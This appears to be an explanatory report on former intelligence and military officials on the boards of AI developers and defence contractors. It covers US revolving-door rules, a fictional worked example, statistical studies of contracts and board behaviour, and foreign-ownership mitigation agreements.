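# Former Intelligence and Security Officials in the Governance of AI Companies

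## What boards do, who the former officials are, and the rules that bind them

Large American companies, above all those that sell to the armed forces, have for decades invited retired generals, intelligence chiefs and national security officials onto their boards. Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now do the same. In 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, appointed to its board Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government networks. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has former national security officials among its advisers. AI developers hold software that foreign intelligence services would like to steal, and they sell to a government that can also regulate them. Someone who spent thirty years in that government knows how such thefts happen and who makes which decisions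 in Washington. That person also has friendships and secrets from the old job, and often other paying clients.

### What a board decides

Managers run a company from day to day, and the board of directors oversees them for the shareholders. The board hires and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the budget and large transactions, such as a merger or an issue of new shares, and monitors how managers handle risk. It acts by vote, so a single director, even a prominent one, cannot give an order to an engineer or stop a product release. Directors also get most of their information about the company from the managers they are supposed to oversee.

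Directors also have legal duties. Most large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have developed two such duties. One, the duty of care, requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent because they had approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, without reading the agreement. If directors inform themselves, act in good faith and have no personal stake, courts rarely second-guess their decision, even a bad one.

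The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the company's interests before their own. A director with a private interest in a decision must disclose it and will normally stay out of the vote (recusal). Loyalty also includes a modest duty of oversight. Since a 1996 case about the health company Caremark, directors can breach this duty by making no good-faith attempt to monitor the company's central risks. For an AI developer, model theft is plausibly such a risk.

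Directors owe both duties to the company and its shareholders, not to the state. In a public benefit corporation, the form that OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen, directors must also weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. A retired general on a board has the same obligations as any other director, except at a few foreign-owned defence contractors, where the government approves certain directors and binds them by written agreement.

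### Four kinds of seat

Companies announce very different appointments in much the same language. A director has a vote, owes duties of care and loyalty, and has a legal right to inspect the company's books. An independent director is not an employee and has no material tie to the company beyond the board seat.

Some directors also sit on a board committee, a smaller group that handles one subject, such as audit or security. Committee members usually have more influence on that subject than other directors, because the committee can question the head of security without the chief executive in the room and can ask for documents that the full board never sees. A committee's formal power depends on its charter. Many committees can only make recommendations, but OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can hold back the release of a model.

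Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of people without shares in the company who elect a majority of its board. Trustees influence the company indirectly, by choosing directors whose judgement they trust and by declining to choose them again. They have no vote on contracts or releases, so their effect on the company may take a year or more to show.

Advisers have the least power. They have no vote and no right to information. The company consults them when it wishes, may ignore their advice, and can end the arrangement without explaining why to shareholders. Their influence depends on whether executives listen, so it is very hard for outsiders to measure.

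### Whom the label covers

"Intelligence community" is the official name for the 18 US agencies and offices that gather and analyse intelligence. They include the NSA, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and the intelligence branches of the armed services and several civilian departments. An intelligence veteran, in the strict sense, held a senior post in one of these 18 bodies. The wider group of former security officials also includes senior military officers and senior staff from defence, homeland security and the National Security Council.

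News reports tend to group former intelligence officials with other former security officials, but the two differ in expertise and in the rules that bind them. A former NSA director has spent years on how intruders get into networks. A former infantry commander or deputy national security adviser may know a great deal about procurement or diplomacy but have no special knowledge of protecting a data centre. The restriction on working for foreign governments applies to people who held intelligence posts, while the strictest lobbying rules apply to former senior Department of Defense officials.

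### Four claims about what they bring

Companies usually justify these appointments by saying they will improve security. To show that one did, documents or witnesses would have to link the former official to a particular decision, such as a new control on who can copy a model, and there would have to be some sign that the decision worked. The announcement of the appointment is not evidence of this. A year without a publicly known breach is weak evidence, because breaches can stay hidden for longer than that.

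The next claim is closer alignment with government, meaning that company and state understand each other's needs better and coordinate more. Contracts, shared threat intelligence and changes in company policy would all be evidence of this if they came after the appointment. But companies that recruit former officials often already sell to the government or have decided to start, so the appointment could as easily be a result of that business as a cause of it.

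Critics respond that these appointments can create conflicts of interest. An official may go easy on a future employer while still in office, or sell access to former colleagues after leaving. A director may also hold shares in, or take fees from, another firm with a stake in the board's decisions. Financial disclosures and recusal records can establish that such an interest existed, but establishing that it changed a decision usually requires an investigation by a court or an inspector general, the internal watchdog of a government agency.

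The last claim is about independence, and people argue it both ways. A retired four-star general with a pension and a reputation might tell a chief executive things that a venture capitalist would not, but might equally defer to managers on a business he does not understand. A lifetime of service may make it hard for a director to refuse a request from an old colleague in government, or may give him the standing to refuse it. Dissenting votes, resignations and decisions that disadvantaged the company would be good evidence of independence. A lack of public disagreement is ambiguous, since boards keep their minutes private.

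### The rules on leaving government

American law does not prohibit the revolving door, the movement of people between government posts and the companies that government buys from or regulates. *Revolving Doors*, an Open Casebook text for law students, describes ethics law as trying "to regulate what it cannot prohibit". Most of the rules limit former officials' contact with government but do not restrict which employers they work for or which boards they join. *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), collects the defence rules, and the intelligence rule is in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*.

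| Rule | What it restricts | How long | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 207, own matters | Representing others to the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that the person worked on personally and substantially | Permanently | All former executive branch employees |
| 18 U.S.C. 207, supervised matters | The same, for matters under the person's responsibility in the last year of service | 2 years | All former executive branch employees |
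| 18 U.S.C. 207, cooling-off period | Trying to influence the former agency on any official matter | 1 year | Senior officials |
| Procurement Integrity Act | Taking pay from a contractor as employee, officer, director or consultant | 1 year from the role or decision | Officials with certain buying roles or decisions worth over $10 million |
| Section 847 of the 2008 defence authorization act | Taking a contractor's pay without a written ethics opinion | 2 years | Defence officials with certain roles in large purchases |
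| Section 1045 of the 2018 defence authorization act | Lobbying the executive branch on defence matters | 1 year for one- and two-star officers, 2 years for three and four stars | Generals, admirals and civilians of equal grade |
| 50 U.S.C. 3073a | Security-related work for foreign governments, or for companies that they control or largely finance | 30 months; permanently for six countries | Holders of designated intelligence posts |
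| Secrecy agreements | Disclosing classified information | For life | Everyone who has held a security clearance |

Section 207 is a criminal statute. The U.S. Office of Government Ethics counts seven prohibitions in it, and the three in the table matter most to future directors. U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2011) defines the offence as making a "communication to or appearance before" a federal official with the intent to influence. A former official who makes no such contact therefore does not break this law. GAO gives the example of someone who administered a contract in government and then helps the contractor with that same contract, which is legal as long as the person neither contacts the agency nor passes on non-public information.

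The Procurement Integrity Act comes closest to a ban on board seats because it names directors, but it forbids only the pay, and only from one contractor for one year. A former official may still accept pay from a division or affiliate of that contractor that makes a different kind of product. The Act also doesn't cover every agency head, because they commonly leave the choice of supplier to contracting officers.

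The late Republican senator John McCain wrote section 1045 to restrict some of the conduct that section 207 allows. It applies to contacts across the Department of Defense and to contacts on defence matters elsewhere in the executive branch. It also covers "lobbying activities", meaning the research and preparation behind a lobbying contact. The department interprets the ban on this behind-the-scenes work as applying only to lobbying of agencies outside defence, according to *Effects of Certain Ethics Requirements on DOD Hiring, Retention, and Operations* (Levine, Barna and colleagues, 2024), a study by the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses.

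Congress has set its strictest limits on work for foreign governments. Anyone who has held a designated intelligence post may not do security-related work for any foreign government for 30 months after leaving it, and may never do such work for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba or Syria. A knowing violation carries up to five years in prison. The head of the person's former agency can grant a waiver of up to five years, but the time it covers does not count towards the 30 months. The person must report such jobs every year. Each agency decides which posts to designate, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Requirements for Certain Employment Activities by Former Intelligence Community Employees* directs agency heads to consider how deep and lasting a post's access to secret programmes is.

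This restriction can apply to a board seat at an American company. The U.S. Code includes companies that a foreign government finances "in whole or in major part" but gives no percentage. When the ban was new, MalaysiaNow (2022) reported that it might extend to companies in which state investment funds hold stakes, depending on how officials interpreted it. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told the outlet he hoped the law would not obstruct legitimate work for allies.

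Anyone who receives a security clearance signs a secrecy agreement that binds them for life, and intelligence officers must also submit their writings for review before publication. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the earnings from a book about the fall of Saigon that Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published without that review. The government did not contend in the case that the book contained classified information.

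Political appointees have also signed ethics pledges under presidential orders, some with longer lobbying bans. A president can revoke these rules, and Presidents Clinton and Trump revoked their own as they left the White House, according to *Three Steps to Help Stop the Pentagon’s Revolving Door* by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.

How well the rules work is hard to establish. GAO found only a handful of reported violations by former defence personnel over a decade, but the Defense Department's inspector general does not count allegations or confirmed cases. In one known case, a retired Air Force captain received probation in 2015 for seeking government business for his new employer after an ethics letter had told him he could not. In another, the inspector general found that a product manager had hidden job talks with Amazon while working on a large Pentagon cloud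 contract, but the Justice Department declined to prosecute.

### A general joins a supplier's board

Suppose that General Hale, a fictional four-star officer, retires as head of a defence intelligence agency on 1 January 2027. On 1 April she joins the board of a company that sells the agency data-analysis software under a $40 million contract, which she personally approved on 1 October 2026.

She may take the seat, but she may not accept the fees or shares that go with it until 1 October 2027, because the Procurement Integrity Act's ban lasts for a year from her decision. Before she accepts any money, she needs a written ethics opinion, and the company has to check that she has one. If a contracting officer had made the award without her, she could draw her fees from the first day, provided she had that opinion where section 847 requires it.

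Until 1 January 2028 she may not try to influence her old agency on any official matter, even informally. She may never try to influence anyone in the executive branch on the contract she approved, and until 1 January 2029 she may not do so on other contracts that were pending under her in her last year. Section 1045 also bars her from lobbying senior officials anywhere in the executive branch on defence matters until 1 January 2029. None of these rules bar her from speaking to members of Congress.

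Inside the company she has a good deal of freedom. She can vote on whether to bid for more of the agency's work, chair the security committee, and explain to the chief executive how the agency assesses risk and which office to approach. Under the Pentagon's reading of section 1045, she can help him prepare for a meeting at the Pentagon but not for one at the White House about a defence contract. If a foreign government's fund had paid for most of the company, she would need a waiver to do security-related work there before 1 July 2029.

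Secrecy may give her the most trouble. Suppose she knows from classified reports that a foreign service has infiltrated a supplier the company depends on. Her duty of care is a reason to warn her fellow directors, but her secrecy agreement forbids it. She can urge them to review the supplier without saying why, or ask the government to warn the company. The other directors do not get the full benefit of what she knows, and they cannot tell how much she is leaving out.

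### Proposals to change the rules

Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, has led the effort to tighten the law. According to LegiScan's *Department of Defense Ethics and Anti-corruption Act of 2019* (2019), the bill she introduced that year would have barred large contractors from employing or paying certain defence officials for four years after they left. Contractors counted as large if their average revenue from the Defense Department or the Energy Department's nuclear weapons work exceeded $1 billion. The 2023 version, described in the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Senator Warren, Representative Kim Reintroduce Department of Defense Ethics and Anti-Corruption Act* (2023), would also stop any contractor from hiring a former defence employee who had managed its contract, and would extend the lobbying ban for generals to four years.

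While the bill has stalled, Warren has sought promises from individual nominees, which bind only the people who make them. According to *Warren Extracts Agreement for Nominees to Refuse Defense Industry Work* (2021), Frank Kendall and Heidi Shyu, President Biden's nominees for senior Pentagon posts, promised not to work for defence firms for four years after leaving office. Novelly (2026), in *Space Force acquisition nominee faces ethics scrutiny over defense industry ties*, describes a similar request to Erich Hernandez-Baquero, a former Raytheon executive.

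Others have asked for smaller changes. POGO wanted to extend the one-year cooling-off period to two years for certain senior officials across the government. GAO recommended that the Pentagon consider making contractors certify, when they bid, that their employees comply with section 1045, as contractors already do for several older rules. The reasoning, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Defense Industry’s Revolving Door*, is that the employer would then share responsibility. Only six of the 11 contractors that answered GAO's survey said they routinely asked job applicants about lobbying restrictions.

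The Pentagon, by contrast, asked Congress in 2020 to loosen section 1045. Roll Call's *Pentagon looks to undo parts of revolving door law* (2020) reports a spokeswoman's explanation that the aim was consistency with the criminal statute. Defense News' *DoD asks to ease lobbying restrictions and these lawmakers are saying no* (2020) quotes a letter in which four House Democrats replied that weak rules at other agencies were no reason to weaken the Pentagon's stronger ones. The attempt failed, but the department tried again in 2026. The new text would restrict the two-year ban to the official's own former agency or office and drop the limits on work behind the scenes, according to Responsible Statecraft's *DoD wants to water down curbs to let ex-officials lobby more*.

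The department argues that strict rules deter recruits and cut it off from what its former people know. The Daily Caller News Foundation noted that the Pentagon cited an independent report, and the Pentagon's wording closely follows the study by Levine and colleagues. Congress ordered that study, which was done for the Pentagon's own ethics office. Its findings are more mixed than the Pentagon's summary. The researchers looked for an effect on retention in personnel records and found no consistent one. They found no data that would test an effect on recruitment. Interviews weakly supported the idea that some officers retire with two stars to avoid the longer ban, and more strongly supported the idea that the rules deter civilians with specialised skills.

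The argument about expertise is better. Large contractors will manage to work with the Pentagon whatever the rules are, but several people told the researchers that many firms new to defence would never enter the market without a former official to explain how it works. Most AI developers are new to defence. However, the rules restrict the people who said this, and some of them earn their living from such work. Their self-interest doesn't weaken the study's criticism of how the rules are drafted, because a former official has to understand four categories of communication and nineteen exceptions to know whether a conversation is legal under section 1045.

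The two sides disagree about what former officials sell when they work behind the scenes. Levine and colleagues argue that the rules are meant to prevent improper influence, and that a person who never contacts the government exerts little. Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, told Responsible Statecraft that consulting out of sight is the well-known way to get around a cooling-off period. A former official can also serve on a board without contacting the government, so a cooling-off period does not prevent the appointment. Of these proposals, only Warren's bill would ban companies from paying former officials for such work, and its general ban would apply only to the largest contractors. A developer with modest defence sales could still appoint an agency head a month after retirement, provided the official had not managed its contract.

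## Large defence contractors: what the statistics show

American law leaves most former officials free to join a government supplier. Researchers have tried to measure how many do so and what happens to the supplier afterwards, mostly with data from large defence contractors and other listed companies. Their estimates range from under 2 per cent of departing officials to over 80 per cent, and both figures are accurate for the different groups they cover.

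### How many officials make the move

GAO's 2021 report has the most careful count. The auditors took the 16 companies with the most Pentagon contracts in fiscal 2019, which mergers later reduced to 14. They matched everyone who had left the Defense Department from 2014 to 2019 against tax records and the companies' lists of employees, independent contractors and directors. Of the 100,660 leavers who had held senior or acquisition posts, 1,718 (1.7 per cent) were working for one of the 14 companies in 2019.

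Of these 1,718 people, 75 had been generals or admirals and 27 had been senior civilians. The other 1,616 were acquisition officials, who manage programmes or award contracts, and none of them ranked above colonel or the equivalent. Seven weapons makers employed 1,580 of the 1,718, led by Raytheon Technologies with 315, Northrop Grumman with 289 and General Dynamics with 287. McKesson, which distributes medicines and had $2.7 billion in Pentagon contracts that year, employed ten or fewer.

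Everyone else who left the department was somewhat more likely than the officials to end up at these companies, at 2.5 per cent. This is weak evidence against the idea that contractors mainly want people with power over purchases. However, GAO's tables count only people the companies hired after 2016 in the 1,718, so the true share of officials may be higher.

Ten companies gave the auditors lists naming 816 former officials, but government records showed 1,149 at the same companies. Several companies explained that their personnel systems could not easily identify former Pentagon staff. A company that cannot identify its former officials will find it hard to check whether they obey the lobbying rules.

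The much higher figure comes from *March of the Four-Stars*, a Quincy Institute brief by Hartung and Fisher (2023). They followed the 32 four-star generals and admirals who retired between June 2018 and July 2023, and found 26 of them in the arms industry.

| | GAO | Hartung and Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| Who left | 100,660 senior and acquisition officials, from captains and mid-grade civilians upwards | 32 four-star officers |
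| Where they went | 14 of the largest contractors | Contractors of any size, and lobbying firms, consultancies and investors with arms business |
| Roles that count | Employee, independent contractor, director | The same, plus unpaid or occasional adviser, lobbyist and financier |
| Share | 1.7% | 81% |

The definition of the arms industry explains part of the gap. In the brief's table, 19 of the 26 officers were directors or advisers at contractors, usually small or medium-sized ones. Five had no post at a contractor. The brief includes one of those five, General Robert Brooks Brown, because he heads the Association of the United States Army, a non-profit that lobbies for Army spending and takes money from contractors. Another, Admiral Robert Burke, joined a personnel consultancy whose clients include the Navy and Lockheed Martin.

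Rank explains most of the remaining difference between the two figures. Only five or six of the 32 four-star officers (the brief gives both numbers) joined one of the ten largest contractors. That is 16 to 19 per cent, still about ten times GAO's rate for a much lower-ranking group. The four-star figure is more relevant to judging the appointment of a former agency head. It also means that a company board seat is a normal part of retirement at that rank, so the seat alone is poor evidence of a special bargain between officer and company.

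A third count has no denominator, so it can't be used to calculate a rate. POGO's *New Report Exposes Path of Top Pentagon Officials to Pentagon Contractors* announced a public database of more than 380 high-ranking officials and officers who had joined contractors as lobbyists, directors, executives or consultants within two years of leaving. POGO built the database because the Pentagon's database of ethics opinions was not open to the public and POGO considered it incomplete.

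All these figures count jobs and do not show whether the work involves conflicts of interest. GAO came closest to measuring this in 2008, when it estimated that at least 422 former officials at 52 contractors could have been working on contracts that their old agency, office or command was responsible for. Such work can be legal under current rules, and GAO treated the estimate as a sign that the Pentagon needed to monitor it, not as a count of violations.

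Former officials are also common outside the defence industry. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* covers 12,869 firms from 2000 to 2018 and reports that half had someone in a top post who had worked for an executive branch agency.

Directors with military experience are much rarer. The recruiter Korn Ferry's *From the Bunker to the Boardroom* (2026) puts them at around 3 per cent of directors in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. At that rate, roughly one ten-seat board in four would still include a veteran.

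### Favour, knowledge or coincidence

Suppose the company General Hale joined in the earlier example wins a larger contract from her old agency a year later. The contracting officer may once have served under her and favoured the company, in which case the taxpayer would probably get a worse product. Or Hale may have told the engineers that analysts abandon any tool that takes a week to learn, and the company rewrote its software and deserved to win.

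A third possibility is that the agency knew little about the company and relied on Hale's reputation instead of checking for itself. That saves time, but it costs money if her judgement is poor. Finally, the company may have invited Hale because it had already been winning business from the agency for years, in which case she made no difference.

These four explanations look identical in a table of contracts. Researchers can rule out the last one, at least partly, by studying changes that the company did not choose, such as a director's death or an election. Favouritism and knowledge are harder to separate because the same person brings both to the company and takes both away, so researchers have to look at which companies gain and how well they perform.

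Officials can also favour a company before they join it. Hartung and Fisher recount that General James Cartwright, while second in command of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stopped the Army from cancelling a Raytheon surveillance balloon in 2010, and joined Raytheon's board after he retired. He may have done so because he thought the balloon was worth keeping. But if it was a favour, a study that compares a company's contracts before and after an appointment would count it in the "before" period, and so would underestimate the effect or miss it.

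### Former officers and contract values in 27 countries

*Political Connections and Government Contracting* (Cumming, Javakhadze and Suleymanov, 2024), a working paper of the European Corporate Governance Institute, uses the largest data set on contract values. The data cover 270,143 contracts that 27 governments awarded to listed companies between 2009 and 2017. They include Australia, Canada and 25 European countries, but not the United States.

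The researchers checked whether the winners of 34,775 defence contracts had a former member of the buying country's armed forces on their board or in management. They compared contract values after allowing for company size, profitability, research spending and board size, as well as year, industry and country. Companies with a military connection won contracts worth about 40 per cent more. The figure was 88 per cent for high-ranking former officers and 26 per cent for lower ranks.

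These percentages are too low because the paper reports the model's coefficients directly as percentage increases. The model predicts the natural logarithm of a contract's value, so this approximation is accurate only for small coefficients. The paper reports a coefficient of 0.396 as an increase of 39.6 per cent, but the exact increase is e^0.396 − 1, or 49 per cent.

| Former military personnel at the company | Coefficient | Increase as reported | Exact increase |
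|---|---|---|---|
| Any rank | 0.396 | 40% | 49% |
| High rank | 0.876 | 88% | 140% |
| Lower rank | 0.262 | 26% | 30% |

The gap between the ranks is uncertain, because the margin of error around the high-rank estimate is wide enough to include the lower-rank one. The contracts are also small by the standards of the American weapons industry, with a median value of $55,000 in the full sample.

Cumming and colleagues interpret the pattern as influence. Military connections had no clear effect on the value of non-defence contracts, so the result is not just due to well-run companies liking to hire officers. But retired officers also know more about defence purchasing than about other government purchasing, and generals usually know more than colonels. The findings on contract type and rank therefore fit the knowledge explanation as well as they fit favouritism.

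The military estimates also compare different companies with each other, so they could reflect lasting differences, such as those between a specialist arms maker and a firm that occasionally sells the army radios. For former government employees in general, the paper reports comparisons both across companies and within the same company over time. Across companies, having a former government employee on the board or in management was associated with a 6-percentage-point higher chance of winning any contract in a given year. Within the same company, the difference was 1 point, so most of the original gap came from the kind of company that employs former officials. The paper does not report the same check for military connections, where the gap might shrink in the same way.

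The best evidence that connections matter comes from companies that lost one. The researchers identified companies where a connected person had died, or had retired after the age of 65. Among companies with only one or two such people, losing one cut the chance of winning a contract by about 5 percentage points, though this estimate rests on fewer than 400 observations. In a larger comparison with companies that had lost nobody, the fall was 2 to 3 points over the next two years. Companies do not choose when a director dies, so coincidence is a much less likely explanation for these results. They do not show whether connected people help through favour or knowledge, because a company loses both at once.

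The paper estimates that a connection raises contract value by 63 per cent in a country with an average score on the rule of law, but by 9 per cent in a country one standard deviation above average. The United States scores well on such measures, so the effect there would be modest if the pattern held. Connections were also worth more to foreign companies (54 per cent) than to companies with a local presence (30 per cent). This difference makes sense if officials rely on a familiar director when they know little about the bidder, whereas favouritism would not obviously produce it.

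### The American evidence

*Politically Connected Boards of Directors and The Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (Goldman, Rocholl and So, 2013) examines government contracts after the 1994 elections, when the Republicans took both houses of Congress from the Democrats, a change that no company controlled. Companies whose boards had ties to the Republicans then received significantly more in contracts, and those whose boards had ties to the Democrats received significantly less.

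The directors knew as much about procurement after the election as before it, so general expertise cannot explain the change. Access to the people newly in power explains it better. The result applies less well to retired officers and intelligence chiefs, whose value to a company seldom depends on which party is in power. It also comes from an election more than thirty years ago and covers government procurement in general rather than defence specifically.

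A more recent study found a similar pattern, though its design is weaker. *Bringing home the bacon* (Wasson and Quinn, 2023) used hand-collected data on the government experience of directors at S&P 500 companies from 2017 to 2020. Companies with former officials on the board won more government contracts, both in dollars and as a share of revenue, and were more likely to receive contracts connected with the COVID-19 pandemic. Lobbying was related to pandemic contracts but not to ordinary ones.

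Wasson and Quinn conclude that the revolving door is "paying off for companies". Their data show a correlation between directors with government experience and contracts, but four years of annual figures cannot rule out that companies recruit former officials when they expect more government work. They also deliberately define government experience broadly, so the result is an average over many kinds of career and may be very different for a former intelligence chief.

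Only one of the American studies, *The Lion's Share*, tries to tell favouritism from merit. It examines an unexpected surge in defence spending, during which companies that lobbied received about a third more in defence contracts than companies that did not. The pattern was similar for companies with politically connected boards. The extra money went mostly to companies with limited ability to do the work efficiently, and mostly through contracts that received less scrutiny.

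That is what one would expect from favouritism. If former officials helped mainly by explaining what the buyer needs, the gains should appear at least as clearly among capable companies and under close inspection. The paper does not claim to have established causation, and it also finds some support for the merit explanation. Still, competition and inspection seem to limit the benefit of a connection, which is a reason to pay attention to how the government awards a contract as well as who sits on the supplier's board.

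### Profits and company value

If connected contractors exploited the government, one would expect them to earn unusually high profits. Wang (2013), in *Political Connections of the Boards of Directors and Defense Contractors' Excessive Profits*, tested this at the Naval Postgraduate School, a university for military officers. Earlier work had shown that large defence contractors earn more than similar companies in their industries. Wang took 96 publicly traded companies from the 500 largest defence contractors of 2008. For each year from 2007 to 2009, he compared each company's return on assets (profit relative to what it owns) with that of a similar-sized company in the same industry that was not on his list.

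The excess profits were smaller at companies with politically connected boards. Wang suggests that experienced directors may restrain managers from seeking profits that would provoke government auditors. If so, a former official on the board protects taxpayers as well as the company.

The data also fit less flattering explanations. Return on assets covers a company's entire business, and the sample runs from Lockheed Martin, with $29 billion in defence contracts, to Campbell Soup, with $89 million. Campbell's profits are almost no guide to what it charges the armed forces. The companies with the most connected boards may also be the ones that sell mainly weapons, often on contracts that limit profit. If connections help less efficient companies win work, as *The Lion's Share* suggests, favoured companies might win more contracts and still make less profit on them.

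Research on company value is similarly mixed. Wang cites earlier work by Goldman and colleagues in which share prices rose when companies announced the nomination of a politically connected director, so investors at least expected a benefit. *Do Outside Directors with Government Experience Create Value?* describes two rival views. One is that such directors help companies that depend on government as a customer or regulator. The other is that they approve whatever managers propose because they know too little about accounting and finance to challenge them.

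Cumming and colleagues found in international data that contracts companies owed to their connections were associated with slightly lower company value in richer countries and slightly higher value in poorer ones. In richer countries, a typical increase in such contracts was associated with a 1.6 per cent fall in value, which is only just statistically significant by the loosest conventional standard. These contractors' investment also responded less to market opportunities. The researchers suspect that managers were devoting money and attention to winning and fulfilling government contracts when better business was available elsewhere.

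Li and Rainville (2021) found in *Do Military Independent Directors Improve Firm Performance?* that companies whose directors included military veterans tended to have a lower market value relative to their assets and to spend less on research and development. The directors may not have caused either, because mature companies with little need for research may be more inclined to recruit veterans. Whether they did matters to an AI developer, whose value depends on research.

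### Whether military directors stand up to management

Dismissing a failing chief executive is one of the strongest ways directors can show independence from managers. Boards do this less often than shareholders might wish, partly because the chief executive often helped choose the directors. *The role of military directors in holding the CEO accountable* (Pavićević and Keil, 2025) examines whether outside directors with a military background behave differently. The study covers 865 listed American manufacturers between 2010 and 2020, about a quarter of which had at least one such director.

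Boards with a military director were more likely to dismiss the chief executive when the company performed badly. The researchers attribute this to values acquired in the armed forces, where officers answer personally for what happens under their command. They also interviewed more than 30 directors, who between them had served on the boards of nearly 50 listed companies. According to their article for managers, *Research* (2025), these directors described the military habit of giving each person a precisely defined responsibility and reviewing performance openly. Ordinary boards, by contrast, often discuss a chief executive's failings in hallway conversations.

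The effect was stronger when the military director sat on the nominating committee, which proposes new directors, according to a summary by the Strategic Management Society. It was weaker when the chief executive also chaired the board. Several interviewees had raised this problem, and the researchers then confirmed it in their data. Other sources of a chief executive's power mattered less. Kanebridge News' *CEOs Face More Accountability When a Board Member Has Military Experience* reports that the effect held for chief executives with long tenure or large shareholdings.

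A company that wants a former officer to act as a check on management should therefore separate the roles of chair and chief executive and put the officer on an important committee. An adviser has no vote and would not benefit from either arrangement.

The finding supports only limited conclusions. A military background can mean a few years as a lieutenant decades ago, so most of these directors are probably not retired generals or former agency heads. Boards that already intended to be strict may have recruited directors known for strictness. The study also measures whether the board dismissed the chief executive, and a dismissal can be a mistake. Boeing is an exception to the tendency. Pavićević and Keil cite it as a company that kept its chief executive, Dave Calhoun, through more than four years of decline. A retired admiral, John Richardson, sat on its board throughout.

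Other studies of military directors find little sign that they are independent of management. The abstract of *Military veterans on the board and executive compensation* reports that more powerful chief executives are more likely to appoint independent directors who have served in the military, and that boards with more of these directors award executives higher pay. Other research on pay has found the opposite. Ramsey and Li (2024), in *Military independent directors and merger activity*, found that companies with more such directors made fewer and smaller acquisitions. This could mean that the directors restrain managers who want to build empires, but the drop occurred mainly at companies with weak chief executives, where restraint was least necessary. Ramsey and Li conclude that these directors do not solve the problem of managers acting in their own interests.

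The findings on pay and dismissal can both be true. A director may defer to a chief executive in good years, approve generous pay and still vote for dismissal when results collapse. If powerful chief executives do pick veterans because they expect loyalty, the dismissal finding is more impressive, since the directors would be acting against the people who chose them. But a board that acts only after bad financial results would be of limited use against a risk such as the theft of an AI model, which may not affect the accounts for years.

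These studies concern directors' independence from managers, not from government. They do not measure, for example, whether a retired general is more or less willing than other directors to refuse a Pentagon request. A study of that would need records of such requests and of how directors voted on them.

### Intelligence veterans and young companies

None of the studies above separates intelligence veterans from other former officials. Cumming and colleagues count former employees of central governments and armed forces, Wasson and Quinn count government experience of any kind, and Pavićević and Keil count military service. Only one of the 32 officers whom Hartung and Fisher followed, Admiral Michael Rogers, had run an intelligence agency. He led the NSA until 2018, and their table lists one position for him as a director or adviser at a contractor and one lobbying role.

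Journalists have covered the group more closely than statisticians have. Bloomberg's *From CIA to CEO* (2026) describes former CIA officers who founded AI companies, among them Brian Carbaugh of Andesite and Aaron Brown of Lumbra. They build tools for drawing usable conclusions from scattered data, a problem they met in the field. Investors doubted them at first because of their bureaucratic backgrounds, but later funded them. The knowledge explanation is most plausible here, because the founders used to be the kind of customer they now sell to. But the article covers founders who raised money, so it cannot show how many others failed.

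Eliet-Doillet notes that research on the revolving door has concentrated on large, established firms and that little is known about its effect on small, private start-ups. A former official might matter more to a start-up, which has no track record with the government, than to an established firm, just as connections mattered more to foreign bidders in the international data.

AI developers fit neither description well. OpenAI and Anthropic are far larger than ordinary start-ups, but they earn most of their money from businesses and consumers rather than from the armed forces. Five of the 14 companies in GAO's count sold the Pentagon ordinary commercial goods and services, and they employed few former officials. FedEx had 48, and the other four had ten or fewer each. If AI developers recruited for the same reasons, they would have little use for a retired general. They appoint such people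 anyway, which suggests that they want something besides contracts, such as protection against foreign spies or a better hearing from officials who may later regulate them.

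## Foreign-owned contractors: directors with a written duty to the government

American defence suppliers with foreign owners have less choice than most companies about appointing former security officials. If they want classified work, the Pentagon can require them to have board members who are US citizens, hold security clearances and have no ties to the owner. Unlike ordinary directors, these board members accept written duties to the US government. They are often retired generals, former intelligence officials or former Pentagon executives.

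The government worries that a foreign owner could use its control of a contractor to obtain secrets or disrupt a contract. Officials call this foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). It is regulated under section 117.11 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), which the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) applies to most contractors. The law firm Holland & Knight (2022) put the number of facilities under some form of FOCI arrangement at more than 600.

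### From a board resolution to a proxy agreement

A company that seeks a clearance reports its foreign ties on a form. Officials then consider how much control the foreign party has, how sensitive the information is, and whether the country concerned has a record of spying on the United States. The rule can apply if a foreign party has the power to interfere, even if it has never done so. A cleared company that refuses a remedy loses its clearance and therefore its classified contracts.

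Some remedies do not change the board. If the influence comes from a loan or a large foreign customer, the company can repay the loan or find other customers. If it comes from ownership, the remedy depends mainly on how much control the shares give. The table draws on the regulation, DCSA's contractor guide *Mitigation Agreements*, and slides from NDIA, a defence industry association.

| Arrangement | Foreign owner's position | New directors | What the owner keeps |
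|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Too few votes to elect a director | None | Its shares and votes |
| Security control agreement | A right to a board seat, but no control | At least one outside director | Its board seat |
| Special security agreement | Control | Outside directors, usually three, who outnumber the owner's | A minority of seats and a voice in the business |
| Proxy agreement | Control | Usually three proxy holders, who vote the owner's shares | A veto over a few large decisions |
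| Voting trust | Control | Usually three trustees, who hold legal title to the shares | Much the same as under a proxy agreement |

A foreign owner that controls a contractor can often operate under either a special security agreement or a proxy agreement. Under a special security agreement, the owner keeps its own representatives on the board, but the company may need a government finding, called a national interest determination, before it can access top secret material, intelligence or nuclear weapons data. A proxy agreement removes that requirement, but the owner keeps little more than the profits and a veto over matters such as mergers and bankruptcy.

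### Who may serve, and what the security committee does

Outside directors, proxy holders and trustees must be US citizens who live in the United States. They must hold a clearance as high as the company's and have had no previous dealings with the company, its affiliates or the owner. The regulation does not require a career in government, but former officials are obvious candidates because they have held clearances for decades and know how the government expects people to handle secrets.

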